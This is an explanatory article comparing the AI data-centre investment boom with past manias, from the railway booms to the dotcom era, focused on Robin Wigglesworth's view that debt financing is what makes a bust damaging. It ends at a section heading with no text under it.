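# Robin Wigglesworth on the AI boom, the dotcom bubble and past investment manias

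## Wigglesworth and the past manias used as comparisons

Robin Wigglesworth is a journalist at the Financial Times (FT) and edits FT Alphaville, its blog on markets and finance. He also writes about financial history, and has compared current spending on artificial intelligence (AI) with earlier investment manias, above all the railway booms of the nineteenth century. Most of the AI spending goes into data centres, which house the chips that run AI models. In *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on ‘Scaling’ AI*, the economist Servaas Storm (2025) puts the 2025 capital expenditure of Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon at roughly $380 billion. Analysts call such companies hyperscalers because they run data centres on the largest scale. Capital expenditure, or capex, is spending on long-lived assets such as railway track, cable or chips.

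A bubble is a rise in asset prices well above any reasonable estimate of the income the assets will bring, and some writers add that the buying must be irrational. An investment mania is a period in which investors pour money into one new industry because they expect others to keep buying or fear missing out. An overbuild occurs when companies construct more capacity than customers will pay for at prices that cover its cost. A mania often brings both a bubble and an overbuild, but it doesn't have to. Share prices can rise far above what earnings justify in an industry that builds very little, and a railway company can lay far too much track while its shares trade at a sensible price.

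Wigglesworth was the Financial Times' US markets editor and then its global finance correspondent, according to Sam Freedman (2026) in *How much debt is too much?*. He now runs the FT's Alphaville blog from Oslo, with writers in London and New York (Leigh Bureau, *Robin Wigglesworth*). He and the columnist Gillian Tett also host *The Story of Money*, an FT podcast on the history of finance. Alex Sword, in *FT Alphaville Editor on engagement, contrarianism and controversy in financial services*, first noticed the blog for its regular scepticism about private markets and cryptocurrencies, though Wigglesworth told him that it is not an opinion site but a place where experts dig into whatever interests them. Wigglesworth's book *A Fabulous Debt*, published in September 2026, is a history of bonds, which are loans that the lender can sell to others. Jay Weiser (2026), in *The Latest Bond Thriller*,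 reviewed it as a story of constant innovation and recurring crashes, and drew from it a warning about leverage, or investing with borrowed money. Wigglesworth is not a habitual alarmist about borrowing, however, and told Freedman that he had never belonged to "the tribe of debt scolds".

### His columns and interviews on the AI boom

Four pieces from 2025 and 2026 bear most directly on the comparison.

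- 4 November 2025: "How many 'bragawatts' have the hyperscalers announced so far?", an FT column on the data-centre capacity that the big operators have promised. The joke is on the gigawatt, one billion watts, the unit in which companies state how much electrical power a large data centre can draw.
- 11 November 2025: an FT column whose headline quotes a description of the worldwide construction of data centres as "an extraordinary and sustained capital markets event". Its subject is the bank JPMorgan's estimates of what the construction will cost and what it would have to earn.
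- 31 August 2026: an interview in Axios' *Stocks are sexy, but bonds are the most important market* (2026). He used to be "profoundly relaxed" about whether AI was a bubble, he said, and had begun to worry because debt was now feeding the boom. His parallels were the railways of the nineteenth century and American housing in the 2000s.
- Undated, but given when his book was new: an interview with a market research firm, Crisil Coalition Greenwich's *Everything flows from bonds*. Here he compares the volume of AI bonds with that of American railway bonds, and argues that big technological leaps quite often come through manias.

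The New York Times also ran an opinion piece by Wigglesworth on 26 August 2026, a few days before the Axios interview. Storm cites both November columns, but for JPMorgan's arithmetic rather than Wigglesworth's judgement of it. The interviews are better evidence of what Wigglesworth thinks, although Axios edited and condensed its conversation with him.

Wigglesworth's colleagues wrote several FT columns on the same question. Robin Harding wrote "The AI boom is not a bubble" and John Thornhill wrote "AI's double bubble trouble". Tim Harford (2025) observed in *Are bubbles good, actually?* that people discussing AI keep bringing up the railway bubble.

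Wigglesworth's distinctive emphasis is on how investors pay for a boom. He told Axios that bubbles are very hard to identify, and that a stock market in which people overreach and lose money is working as intended. When a share falls, its owner is poorer but the company owes no more than before. Debt is different because a borrower has to pay interest whether or not customers turn up. If it cannot, the lender takes the loss and may stop lending to businesses unconnected to the boom. In the Crisil Coalition Greenwich interview, he described the stock market as the visible part of the iceberg and said that it is "the bond market that tends to cause problems". The past manias are a fair test of that claim because investors paid for them in quite different ways.

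### The British railway mania of the 1840s

Most commentators on AI have this episode in mind when they mention railways. In the two interviews, Wigglesworth speaks of nineteenth-century railways in general and gives figures only for American ones, so what follows is general history rather than his argument.

The mania began with the success of the first British trunk lines, which paid good dividends. Interest rates were low in the early 1840s, and savers who earned little on government bonds looked for better returns. Railway share prices roughly doubled between 1843 and the summer of 1845. Promoters responded by proposing hundreds of new lines, each of which needed its own act of Parliament.

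Buyers put down a deposit on the shares, often around a tenth of the full price, and agreed to pay the rest in instalments, known as calls, as construction went on. They could therefore hold a large position for a small sum, and if the price rose they could sell at a profit before any call arrived. Many took on far more shares than they could ever have paid for in full.

Share prices turned in the autumn of 1845, when building had barely begun. Parliament authorised thousands of miles of line in 1846, and companies that already had their acts began calling on shareholders for the money they had pledged. Investment rose from about 5% of British GDP in 1844 to about 13% in 1847, two years after share prices peaked. These percentages are rough because nobody kept national accounts in the 1840s and economists reconstructed the figures much later. Many shareholders sold other shares to meet the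 calls, which pushed prices down further. By 1850 railway shares had fallen about two thirds from their peak. Construction fell too, and the economist Paul Krugman, writing about AI in his newsletter, blames the plunge in capital spending for the nasty recession that came with it.

The railways outlasted the mania. Britain had about 2,000 miles of line in 1844 and about 6,000 in 1850, even though companies never built roughly a third of what Parliament had authorised. The Daily Star's *There's no such thing as a 'good' bubble*, which otherwise criticises the defenders of bubbles, credits this network, then the most extensive in the world, with helping to bring about decades of prosperity. Little of that prosperity reached the people who had bought shares in 1845. The historians Harford consulted took a less favourable view than the popular one of whether such a legacy justifies the losses.

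The British case does not fit neatly into Wigglesworth's distinction between shares and debt. Although the mania was in shares, a shareholder who had paid a tenth of the price and owed the rest was in much the same position as a borrower, and the unpaid part caused much of the harm.

### American railroads and the Panic of 1873

Railroads in the United States relied far more on bonds, and Wigglesworth himself returns to this overbuild. His book, as Axios summarises it, traces the Panic of 1873 to a mania for railroad bonds. The slump that followed was known as the Great Depression until that name was given to the slump of the 1930s.

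Jay Cooke, a Philadelphia banker, took on the financing of the Northern Pacific, a railroad meant to run from the Great Lakes to the Pacific coast through country with few people and little freight. Smithsonian Magazine quotes the historian Richard White's view that it was, in hindsight, probably the riskiest investment Cooke ever made. The magazine also reports that railroad owners often made more money from construction, land and mineral rights than from running trains, which helps to explain why such lines went ahead. An owner could profit from building a line that would never carry enough traffic to repay its bondholders.

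Cooke's bank could not sell enough of the bonds and closed in September 1873. According to the New York Fed's *Crisis Chronicles* (2016), other banks then began to fail, consumers and businesses pulled back, and the country entered its longest depression on record. *Crisis Chronicles* also attributes the panics of 1837 and 1857 to railroad investments that went wrong. In all three panics, doubts about a railroad turned into doubts about banks. Wigglesworth is referring to this chain of events when he says that shocks "ripple through credit".

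He also compares the scale of AI borrowing with that of the American railroads. He told Crisil Coalition Greenwich that the railroads had issued some $5 billion to $6 billion of bonds by 1890, which he reckons is equivalent to $10 trillion when adjusted for the size of today's economy. He put the bonds for AI data centres and the power stations that supply them at "a few trillion dollars' worth".

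The conversion is reasonable as a rough guide, since $10 trillion is about a third of current annual US output and the railroad bonds were at least as large a share of output in 1890. But the railroad total built up over about four decades and includes bonds sold well after the panic, so it doesn't measure the 1873 mania. Comparing totals also leaves out the pace of borrowing. AI companies have done most of theirs within a few years, and lenders may find a smaller total harder to absorb when it builds up that quickly.

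### Internet shares and fibre-optic networks

People who speak of "the dotcom bubble" tend to conflate two booms of the late 1990s, one in the shares of internet companies and the other in the physical networks that would carry their traffic. The same excitement drove both, but the money came from different sources and different people bore the losses.

Internet companies needed little capital. In *Silicon Valley and the AI boom called*, syndicated from the FT in The Irish Times, a columnist recalls that almost anyone could put up a home page for next to nothing. Investors bought shares in firms with small revenues and no profits, expecting users to come first and earnings later. The excess spread well beyond those firms. The cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE), a common measure of valuation, divides share prices by average inflation-adjusted profits over the previous ten years.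 For the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, it reached 44.19 in December 1999, which Storm gives as its all-time high. The S&P 500 later lost 49% of its peak value. The Nasdaq index, where most of the technology companies were listed, fell by nearly 80% between March 2000 and October 2002.

The telecoms boom involved real construction. American telecoms companies spent $444 billion on capex between 1996 and 2001, according to The Irish Times, and the industry laid more than 80 million miles of optical fibre from the mid-1990s to the end of the boom. That mileage must count single strands of glass, since one cable holds dozens or hundreds of them. The industry borrowed most of the money for this build-out.

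The carriers' forecasts were part of their mistake. Executives repeated the claim that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days or so, when over most of the period it was doubling about once a year. Annual doubling is still very fast, but over five years the gap between the two rates becomes enormous. Several carriers laid cable along the same routes, each planning as if it would win most of the traffic, while better equipment kept raising the amount of data a single strand could carry. Equipment makers also engaged in some circular financing, in which a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that then spends the money on the supplier's products. They lent to carriers, and so funded part of the demand for their own equipment.

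When the capacity came into use, its price collapsed, but the companies still owed the same interest on their debt. Global Crossing, which had built undersea cables, filed for bankruptcy in January 2002. WorldCom's bankruptcy that July was the largest in American history at the time. Fraud as well as excess capacity brought WorldCom down. It had recorded billions of dollars of running costs as capital expenditure, which made its profits look far larger than they were.

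Wigglesworth draws on the part of this history that concerns networks. He names fibre-optic cable and the railways among the leaps that came through manias, and says little about internet shares in either interview. According to the 2025 FT column in The Irish Times, the big AI companies were unlikely to collapse as WorldCom did, because they were profitable and were not relying on debt. Wigglesworth agreed in August 2026 that they were very profitable, but he told Axios that the mania was by then "definitely being fueled by debt and off-balance sheet debt".

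The telecoms bust nonetheless suggests that debt alone does not decide how much damage a mania does. The carriers had borrowed heavily and defaulted on a large scale, yet the American recession of 2001 lasted eight months and was mild compared with the slumps that began in 1873 and 2007. This is consistent with Wigglesworth's remark that the hangover from a humdrum investment boom with borrowed money in it tends to be "just a little worse". He reserved "really nasty" for the railways and housing. The telecoms bust probably did less damage because its losses fell largely on bondholders and shareholders, who had no depositors to repay. In 1873 and 2008, the losses reached banks and other institutions whose own creditors could suddenly demand their money back.

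## Signs of overbuilding: announced capacity, debt and circular deals

Wigglesworth's two FT columns of November 2025 are about how much data-centre capacity companies had promised and who would pay for it. Promises alone are evidence only of excitement. An overbuild also requires lenders or shareholders willing to fund construction before the customers arrive.

### Bragawatts and the announced projects

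People in the energy industry began using the word "bragawatts" more than a decade ago for wind and solar projects that nobody was going to build. In 2025 Waldemar Szlezak, head of infrastructure at the private equity firm KKR, applied it to AI in an FT column urging investors to look at the power grid rather than the hype. The Star's *How do you measure AI firms’ gargantuan energy plans?* (2026) gives this history and a rule of thumb from Brad Gastwirth, an analyst at a supply-chain company, who is most suspicious of projects that advertise a gigawatt or more and of companies that have not yet secured the land. Wigglesworth used the word in his headline of 4 November, treating the announcements as boasts until the projects were built.

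Analysts at the bank Barclays made a count in 2025 that shows both the scale of the announcements and the difficulty of adding them up. Thompson, Greenberg and colleagues, in *Powering AI*, tracked at least 45 GW of large American projects. They started from what companies had disclosed publicly and left out many smaller sites. About 30 GW of the total belonged to a handful of names:

- about 13 GW for Amazon
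- 7 GW for Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre venture with several partners
- up to 7 GW for Meta
- 1.4 GW for Elon Musk's company xAI
- under 2 GW for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and some on-site power plants.

The analysts inferred the Amazon figure, the largest item in the 30 GW, from a growth target rather than a list of sites. Amazon expected to double its capacity by 2027, which the analysts calculated would add about 18 GW worldwide, and they assumed that 70% of this would be in the United States. They also thought Meta was more likely to reach 4 GW than 7 GW by 2030, which would reduce the 30 GW to about 27 GW.

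The 45 GW covers only computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads add about a fifth, so the sites would need at least 54 GW. The Decoder's *AI data centers could soon consume as much electricity as one-third* gives Barclays' estimate as 46 GW, at a cost of $2.5 trillion, and compares the electricity use to that of 44 million American households.

Individual sites are also getting much bigger. Only a tenth of existing data centres exceed 50 megawatts, while most of those in development exceed 100, according to Axios' *Data centers' power demand surging faster, new analysis shows* (2025). A local grid may have to supply as much power to one new site as to several old ones. When AI models are trained, thousands of chips work in step on the same calculation and then pause together to exchange results, so a site's demand can jump up and down within seconds. Grid operators have to match supply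 to demand at every moment, and Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI have all warned that these swings could make grids unstable. Thompson and colleagues argued that the shortage of grid power was pushing developers to find electricity elsewhere, and that the shift would last.

A company can announce a data centre long before it has land, permits, a grid connection, turbines, builders and finance, and it may drop the project if it can't get any one of them. The trade publication Capacity reports that too few contractors are able to do the work. OpenAI first said it had committed $1.4 trillion to data centres and later lowered the target to $600 billion. Totals of announced capacity can also count the same capacity twice. In the autumn of 2025 OpenAI announced chip deals for 10 GW with Nvidia, 6 GW with AMD and 10 GW with Broadcom. Those chips have to go in data centres, which OpenAI announces separately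 with other partners.

By September 2026, announced capacity had reached 148 GW, but only about 12 GW, or roughly a twelfth, was running, according to FXStreet (2026). Estimates of how much is under construction differ. The energy research firm BNEF counted 23.1 GW worldwide, including 15.9 GW in the United States, in data that run to 2025. Another research firm, Sightline Climate, estimated that only about 5 GW of the 12 GW due to open in the United States in 2026 was under construction. SemiAnalysis, which tracks sites by satellite, replied that the two largest hyperscalers alone were building more than that. Even the higher estimates are a small fraction of the 148 GW announced.

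These numbers support the joke in Wigglesworth's headline, but they also make an overbuild less likely in the near term, because unbuilt data centres cannot add to a glut. The telecoms carriers did lay their fibre, so a closer parallel is the British railway mania, when companies abandoned about a third of the mileage that Parliament had authorised. The property adviser Knight Frank sees an undersupply of data centres now and expects a lack of power to limit construction for another two or three years. It thinks the risk of an overbuild comes after 2028 and depends partly on how much companies can earn from running AI models.

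### JPMorgan's forecast

The headline of the second column, published on 11 November, comes from the opening of a JPMorgan report, which MacroBusiness' *AI to the moon* (2025) reprinted, so it does not give Wigglesworth's verdict. JPMorgan also earns fees from arranging this kind of finance. Storm credits the bank's capacity forecast to the column of 4 November. His reference list gives both columns' titles and dates, and Bloomberg's *AI’s $5 Trillion Cost Needs Every Debt Market, JPMorgan Says* (2025) appeared on 10 November, the day the report came out, so the forecast must belong with the later column.

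JPMorgan's strategists, led by Tarek Hamid, projected 122 GW of new data-centre capacity from 2026 to 2030, at a cost of $5 trillion to $7 trillion. The lower figure is the bank's own estimate. The upper one is a consultant's figure for AI capex worldwide, so it may cover more than the 122 GW. Dividing the range by 122 gives about $41 billion to $57 billion per gigawatt, which is consistent with the roughly $50 billion used in *Data-Center Buildout Goes Big*. At those rates, Barclays' 45 GW would cost $1.8 trillion to $2.6 trillion, which agrees with the $2.5 trillion in The Decoder. The 148 GW announced by September 2026 would cost about $6 trillion to $8.5 trillion, well above the $5 trillion that the bank expected the whole world to spend by 2030. This is another reason to doubt that companies will build all of it on time.

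The bank expected construction to need about $700 billion in 2026, which the hyperscalers' cash flow and the market for investment-grade bonds (those rated unlikely to default) could probably cover together. It expected the annual need to exceed $1.4 trillion by 2030, more than the markets of 2025 could supply. The Star's *Data-centre boom to dip into every debt market* gives the bank's breakdown of the five-year cost. The first line below is $5 trillion minus the other lines.

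| Source of money | Amount over five years |
|---|---|
| Hyperscalers' own cash | about $1.75 trillion |
| Investment-grade bonds | about $1.5 trillion |
| Private credit and governments | about $1.4 trillion |
| Securitisation | up to $200 billion |
| Leveraged finance | about $150 billion |

Private credit means loans that investment funds make directly to companies. In a securitisation, a borrower sells bonds that it will repay from a pool of income such as data-centre rents. Leveraged finance is lending to companies that already have a lot of debt. The $1.4 trillion in the table is the shortfall the bank expected over the whole period after counting the other sources. The annual need for 2030 is a separate figure that happens to match it.

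The strategists most feared a repeat of the telecoms bust. They calculated that the AI industry would need $650 billion of revenue a year, in perpetuity, to earn a 10% return on the investment. Storm takes this as an implicit warning of a bubble. The strategists wrote that even if everything worked there would be "spectacular winners, and probably some equally spectacular losers".

### Who is borrowing

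Unlike the telecoms carriers, the hyperscalers could at first pay for construction out of profits. In November 2025 they were spending about $500 billion of their $700 billion in annual operating income on capex. Financial weakness among the main builders is the one sign of an overbuild that Wigglesworth finds largely absent, since he accepts that the companies are very profitable.

Figures published since Wigglesworth's columns support him on the debt and make the profits less reassuring. Four technology companies plan to spend more than $740 billion on data centres in 2026, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026), nearly twice the 2025 capex of the four largest hyperscalers. Fortune (2026) reported in June that JPMorgan expects hyperscaler capex to exceed $1.1 trillion in 2027 and operating cash flow to pass $900 billion. The companies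 would then spend about $1.20 for every dollar their businesses brought in, compared with about 70 cents in November 2025. The two ratios use slightly different measures of income, but that doesn't explain such a large change.

The difference has to come from investors. Hyperscalers issued $17 billion of bonds in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026, according to J.P. Morgan Asset Management. In an interview excerpted in The Felder Report, the investment strategist Peter Berezin says the telecoms boom ended when profits came too slowly and the carriers' free cash flow, the cash left after capital spending, declined. He thinks something similar is arguably happening to the hyperscalers.

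JPMorgan has revised its own forecast in the same direction, raising the total to $5.5 trillion, according to Coinlive, with about $4.1 trillion, or three quarters, coming from debt. In the November version, debt made up at most about $3.25 trillion of $5 trillion, or 65%, counting all money from private credit and governments as loans. Coinlive took the new split from another news site, so it warrants some caution, but Fortune also reports that the bank now expects more than $2.1 trillion from high-grade corporate debt, up from $1.5 trillion.

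Borrowing can rise without becoming excessive. A portfolio manager told the credit news service 9fin that each of the big companies could raise $75 billion to $100 billion in the bond market, and that Meta had doubled its debt while its leverage barely rose. Meta could write off a data centre and still repay its bondholders out of advertising revenue, whereas a carrier in 2001 had no comparable business to pay its interest if the new network stood idle.

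Wigglesworth compares the railroad bonds of 1890 with a "few trillion dollars' worth" of AI bonds. That amount fits better with what JPMorgan expects companies to issue by 2030 than with what they have issued so far. In October 2025 the bank counted $1.2 trillion of investment-grade debt linked to AI, according to Bloomberg's *At $1.2 Trillion, More High-Grade Debt Now Tied to AI Than Banks* (2025). That count included all the debt of 75 companies, among them Apple and the electricity supplier Duke Energy, which borrow for many other purposes. AI companies could still stop borrowing, whereas the railroads had already sold their bonds by 1890.

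### Debt that does not appear on the balance sheet

The off-balance-sheet debt that Wigglesworth mentioned to Axios typically arises when a hyperscaler and outside investors set up a separate company to own a data centre. That company borrows money to build it, and the hyperscaler signs a long lease. The loan appears in the separate company's accounts, and the hyperscaler reports only its lease obligations. Lenders accept this because the rent comes from a financially strong tenant, but an outsider who reads the hyperscaler's balance sheet will underestimate how much debt is funding the boom.

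Some of these projects leave very little room for error. In June 2026 the developer Hut 8 sold $4.25 billion of bonds for a data centre in Texas that it had already let in full for 15 years. The bonds covered 95% of the cost, a record for this kind of bond according to J.P. Morgan, which arranged the sale. Buyers of railway shares in 1845 usually put down more than 5%. The bank says that investors are assessing credit carefully and that it sees no blind euphoria, although it has an obvious interest in thinking so.

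Smaller companies carry much of the risk. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, had $35.6 billion of debt at the end of June 2026 and paid $640 million in net interest that quarter. According to FXStreet, it is the only company of its kind and size that publishes accounts. Competitors such as Lambda and Crusoe do not, and neither do many of the separate companies that own data centres, so nobody can add up the sector's debt with confidence. CoreWeave resembles the telecoms carriers more closely than Microsoft or Alphabet does, because it has no older business to fall back on.

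Lenders have become warier. Blakeley (2026), in *The AI boom is running out of credit*, reports that yields on the safest data-centre bonds rose from below 5% at the start of 2026 to nearly 7% by November. Bank analysts warn that selling new bonds gets much harder as yields approach 8%. Paying two percentage points more on all $4.1 trillion of the debt that JPMorgan expects would add about $82 billion a year in interest. Higher rates came too late to stop the carriers' weak projects, but they could stop weak data-centre projects before anyone builds them.

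### Circular deals

Storm, not Wigglesworth, likens the AI industry's deals to the circular financing of the late 1990s. Nvidia said in September 2025 that it would invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which pledged to lease millions of Nvidia's chips for 10 GW of data centres. As part of a chip deal, AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy a tenth of AMD's shares for a penny each. Nvidia also owns about 5% of CoreWeave, another of its customers.

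In both periods, sales overstate demand from independent customers, because some of the money came from the seller. Buying shares in a customer, as Nvidia would with OpenAI, does less damage than lending to it, as the telecoms equipment makers did, because the customer owes no interest. Nvidia's $100 billion would also cover only about a fifth of the cost of 10 GW of capacity, which is $410 billion to $570 billion at $41 billion to $57 billion per gigawatt.

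Wigglesworth's worry about debt applies to the AI boom even though the headline deals involve shares. OpenAI has signed roughly $600 billion of contracts for computing power over five years, many of them on take-or-pay terms, which require it to pay even for capacity it doesn't use. Data-centre companies borrow on the strength of those contracts. Spread evenly, the contracts come to $120 billion a year, and FXStreet puts OpenAI's available funds at barely $130 billion, enough for about 13 months. If OpenAI could not pay, the loss would pass to its suppliers and from them to their lenders.

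Developers can ease the problem by selling shares, because they never have to repay the money. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, raised $81.3 billion in November 2026 in the largest stock-market flotation in history. It had reported a net loss of $104 billion over nine months.

### Capital spending and revenue

In 2025 Azeem Azhar, who writes the newsletter Exponential View, compared booms by dividing each industry's capital spending by its revenue. The ratio was 6 or 7 for AI, about 4 for telecoms at the height of its boom and 2 for American railroads in the 1870s. On this measure, AI companies were building further ahead of demand than the telecoms and railroad companies Wigglesworth compares them with.

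Azhar's ratio makes a new industry look worse than an old one. Railroads had been carrying paying passengers for decades by the 1870s, while AI companies had sold chatbots for less than three years when he calculated it. A high ratio is harmless if revenue soon catches up. The consultancy Bain doubted that it would, estimating that AI companies would need $2 trillion of annual revenue by 2030 to pay for their computing power and would fall $800 billion short. Global Rift finds that revenue is real and growing fast. But with the biggest companies' spending nearly doubling between 2025 and 2026, AI revenue had to roughly double to keep the ratio from rising.

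## How a bubble can form around a technology that works

Railways were a miraculous technology that "literally made the United States", Wigglesworth said on the FT's markets podcast on 5 May 2026, but their bondholders still lost money in one bust after another (Unhedged, *Are AI stocks the new railroad bonds?*, 2026). The host, Katie Martin, suggested that people can lose a great deal on a technology that is indisputably useful, and asked whether the history felt prescient. He said it did, and that with AI the parallels were "slapping you in the face". Some investors draw the opposite lesson, often citing the railways to argue that AI infrastructure cannot be a bubble because the technology is a genuine breakthrough. Private Debt Investor's *Is AI a bubble or is it a tech transformation?* describes this as a common contention.

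He also thinks manias serve a purpose. "The optimal level of bubbles and busts is not zero," he said, because people have to lose their senses before they will pay for construction on this scale. He suspected that investors in AI would at some point lose "an ungodly amount of money", and hoped that in 20 years people might say it had been worth it for the world. The evidence that bubbles form around useful technologies is much better than the evidence that they do more good than harm.

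Many people in the industry agree that AI can be both useful and overpriced. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI, expects AI to transform the economy but also thinks that AI is in a bubble and that many people will lose a lot of money. Thornhill (2025), in *AI's double bubble trouble*, quotes him and concludes that an industrial bubble and a financial bubble are probably happening at once.

### How investors lose money on a useful technology

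A company that develops something useful keeps the profit only until others copy it. Harford illustrates this with the alchemist's fallacy. If someone learned to turn lead into gold, others would soon learn too, and gold would no longer be worth much. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovating companies in the United States kept 3.7% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001, while nearly all the rest went to consumers. That is an average, and a company with a near-monopoly can keep far more, but several companies sell AI models that do much the same work.

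Heavy use of a technology is weak evidence of profit, since a railway can fill every train and still lose money if it charges less than its costs. According to IFA Magazine, the American transcontinental railroads were built on the assumption that profitable businesses would follow once the infrastructure was in place.

Profits can also arrive too late. Companies were selling computers in the 1950s, but computers did little for economic growth until the internet connected them in the 1990s. The investor Ruchir Sharma used this example in an October 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, which the Chinese business site Huxiu summarised in *Who Will Burst the AI Bubble?* (2026). Sharma thinks AI has spread faster than any technology since the Industrial Revolution, but that its effect on productivity could take decades to appear. An investor who can earn 8% a year elsewhere should pay only about $21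 today for a profit of $100 in 20 years' time. A company that borrowed to invest must also pay interest while it waits.

Even a company that makes large profits on time is a bad investment if the shares cost too much. Cisco, which made much of the equipment that directs internet traffic, survived the dotcom crash and kept growing, but its share price took 25 years to return to its March 2000 peak.

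### How long the assets last

When a builder goes bankrupt, somebody else can pay a low price for what it built and put it to use. How much good that does depends on how long the asset lasts.

Suppose a company spends 100 on an asset that earns 6 a year, and its investors could earn 8% elsewhere at similar risk. Earnings are worth less the longer investors have to wait for them. The first year's 6 is worth 5.56 today, and the thirtieth year's is worth only 0.60. In total, the asset's earnings are worth about 68 if it lasts 30 years and about 24 if it lasts five. The company loses money either way and goes bankrupt, and a new owner buys the asset for 20.

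| | Asset lasts 30 years | Asset lasts five years |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the earnings when new | 68 | 24 |
| Builder's loss | 32 | 76 |
| New owner's result, buying at once | gain of 48 | gain of 4 |
| New owner's result, buying after two years | gain of 46 | loss of 5 |

The new owner makes a large profit on the long-lived asset but very little on the short-lived one. Bankruptcies also take time, and a two-year delay turns that small profit into a loss while hardly affecting the return on the long-lived asset.

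Railway track and optical fibre resemble the 30-year asset. Wigglesworth's FT colleague Rob Armstrong pointed out on the podcast that people still use the fibre that ruined its investors. AI chips are closer to the five-year asset, and TechCentral.ie objects to the comparison with cables for this reason. Thornhill cites an essay by Azeem Azhar and Nathan Warren, who estimated that about a third of AI capex goes on short-lived assets such as graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. They estimated that a GPU is useful for the most advanced work for about three years. Its owner can then move it to easier jobs, but the rent falls as newer chips do the same calculations with less electricity. The example therefore favours chips by assuming that earnings stay at 6 until the end.

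The buildings and power connections last much longer. If a third of the 100 were spent on five-year assets and the rest on 30-year ones, all earning at the same rate, the whole would be worth about 53, with the long-lived assets making up 45 of that. But an empty data centre earns nothing from computing. Whoever buys it has to pay for new chips, and will do so only if customers want the capacity.

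When Armstrong asked whether data centres were long-lived productive assets, Wigglesworth pointed to the energy supply rather than the chips, saying the new gas turbines and renewable power would still be useful if AI disappointed. That is plausible where the power stations are connected to the grid. But some developers are building their own supply because they cannot get a grid connection. If one of their data centres is abandoned, its generator cannot supply a nearby town until someone builds a line or moves the generator.

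The short life of chips has some advantages. Azhar and Warren suggested that companies might invest more carefully if they had to earn their money back within a few years. A glut of chips should also clear sooner than a glut of fibre, because surplus chips soon become obsolete. Investors would still lose money, but prices might recover sooner.

### Share prices and speculation

Wigglesworth worries more about bonds than shares, and in his interviews he does not base his argument on valuation ratios. These ratios are the usual way to argue that there is a bubble, but the evidence from them is mixed.

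The Spectator Australia put the cyclically adjusted price-earnings ratio (CAPE) of the S&P 500 at 41.37 in mid-2026, against a long-run median of about 16. In records going back to 1881, it has been higher only in the dotcom bubble, when it peaked at 44.19. The forward price-earnings ratio, which divides the share price by the profits analysts expect over the next year, is less extreme. A table in the essay excerpted in Conffab's *Is It a Bubble?* (2025) gives a median forward ratio of 31 for the largest technology, media and telecoms shares in December 2025, compared with 41 in December 1999. CAPE tends to look too high when profits have grown quickly, because it uses a ten-year average of profits, while the forward ratio tends to look too low if analysts wrongly expect a boom to continue.

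Wigglesworth sees the leading companies' profits as the main difference from the railway age. He said in May that most of these companies would survive losing all the money they were putting into AI, which made him "slightly less worried" than he might have been as a financial journalist in 1872.

But some of those profits come from the boom itself. A chip maker records a sale at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over the years it expects to use the chips. As long as spending keeps rising, the two companies' combined profits exceed what the chips have earned. Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia also reported $69.2 billion of gains outside their ordinary business in the first quarter of 2026, much of it from increases in the value of investments they could not easily sell. These gains raised the S&P 500's total earnings for the quarter by about 12%. A fall in AI valuations would therefore reduce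 reported profits as well as share prices.

The financial historian Liaquat Ahamed wrote in Fortune in June 2026 that investors had taken comfort from big technology companies' profits "until recently". Wigglesworth was also less confident by the time of his Axios interview in August.

On the podcast, Wigglesworth called the AI boom tiny beside the railways, comparing his figure of $10 trillion for railroad bonds with the $1 trillion that Morgan Stanley expected hyperscalers to spend on data centres by 2027. Annual spending gives a fairer comparison. Ahamed puts railroad construction at its peak in the early 1870s at $400 million a year, or nearly 5% of US output. The $740 billion that four technology companies plan to spend in 2026 is about 2.5% of current output, though some of it will go abroad. As a share of output, AI spending is therefore about half the railroad peak, rather than the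 tenth implied by Wigglesworth's figures.

Speculation is easier to find among smaller companies. The Asset reported in October 2025 that investors valued Fermi, a data-centre energy supplier founded that January, at $14.8 billion. They valued Nano Nuclear Energy at $2.3 billion, although it had neither revenue nor a licence to operate. The Asset also reported that investors were buying more with borrowed money, including through leveraged exchange-traded funds, which let small investors multiply the daily gains and losses of a share or index. Palantir, a data and AI company, was trading at 225 times its expected earnings that month, the highest ratio in the S&P 500. Fred Hickey, an investment newsletter editor who relentlessly criticised the dotcom mania, considers the current market even crazier, according to Reuters' *Stock market frenzy is a louder echo of the 1990s*.

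In 1999 hundreds of young companies sold shares to the public, whereas the biggest AI start-ups stayed private until they were enormous. Private investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in October 2025, when it was on course to use up $8.5 billion of cash that year. SpaceX then planned a flotation for 2026 that, according to Unhedged's *Space ecstasy*, might be the largest ever, and Anthropic set the record in November. Small investors could not easily buy into these companies during their early growth, and those who bought at flotation paid a price that already reflected expectations of great success.

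In his interviews, Wigglesworth does not cite new listings or small investors' speculation as evidence. He regards losses on shares as normal, so he would presumably consider them harmful only if borrowed money spread them further.

In March, John Higgins, chief markets economist at the research firm Capital Economics, told Fortune (2026) that, based on valuations alone, one could argue the AI bubble had already burst. Technology shares had become cheaper relative to earnings, and Nvidia's revenue had grown by 73%. Higgins was more worried about a rarer kind of bubble that he thought was still growing. A lower price-to-earnings ratio is reassuring only if the earnings last, and Nvidia's earnings depend on its customers' willingness to keep building.

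The other assessment is an index that economists at the University of Cambridge and London Business School built from press coverage. It put the probability of a bubble at 97% in September 2026, compared with 94% for the period before the dotcom crash. *Academics Say AI Bubble May Be Bursting at This Exact Moment* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the economists used a language model to read about 796,000 articles published by The Economist over 170 years. About 468,000 of them discussed financial markets substantively. The language model scored each of these for signs of a bubble, such as the intensity of speculative stories, and three statistical models turned the scores into probabilities. Journalists warn of bubbles far more often than bubbles occur, so the economists looked for periods when the warnings were stronger than usual.

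The 97% is weaker evidence than it sounds, because it measures how one magazine writes about markets, and writers who remember 1999 may now use the word "bubble" sooner than their predecessors did. A language model may also recognise an article from 1999 and draw on information about what happened next, which would make the index look better at detecting past bubbles than it would have been at the time. The index shows that alarm is unusually widespread, but it can't predict when a crash will happen. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) noted that Taiwan's main share index fell by a record 3,738 points in November, but the higher an index is, the smaller the percentage fall needed to set a record in points.

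### Robin Harding's objection

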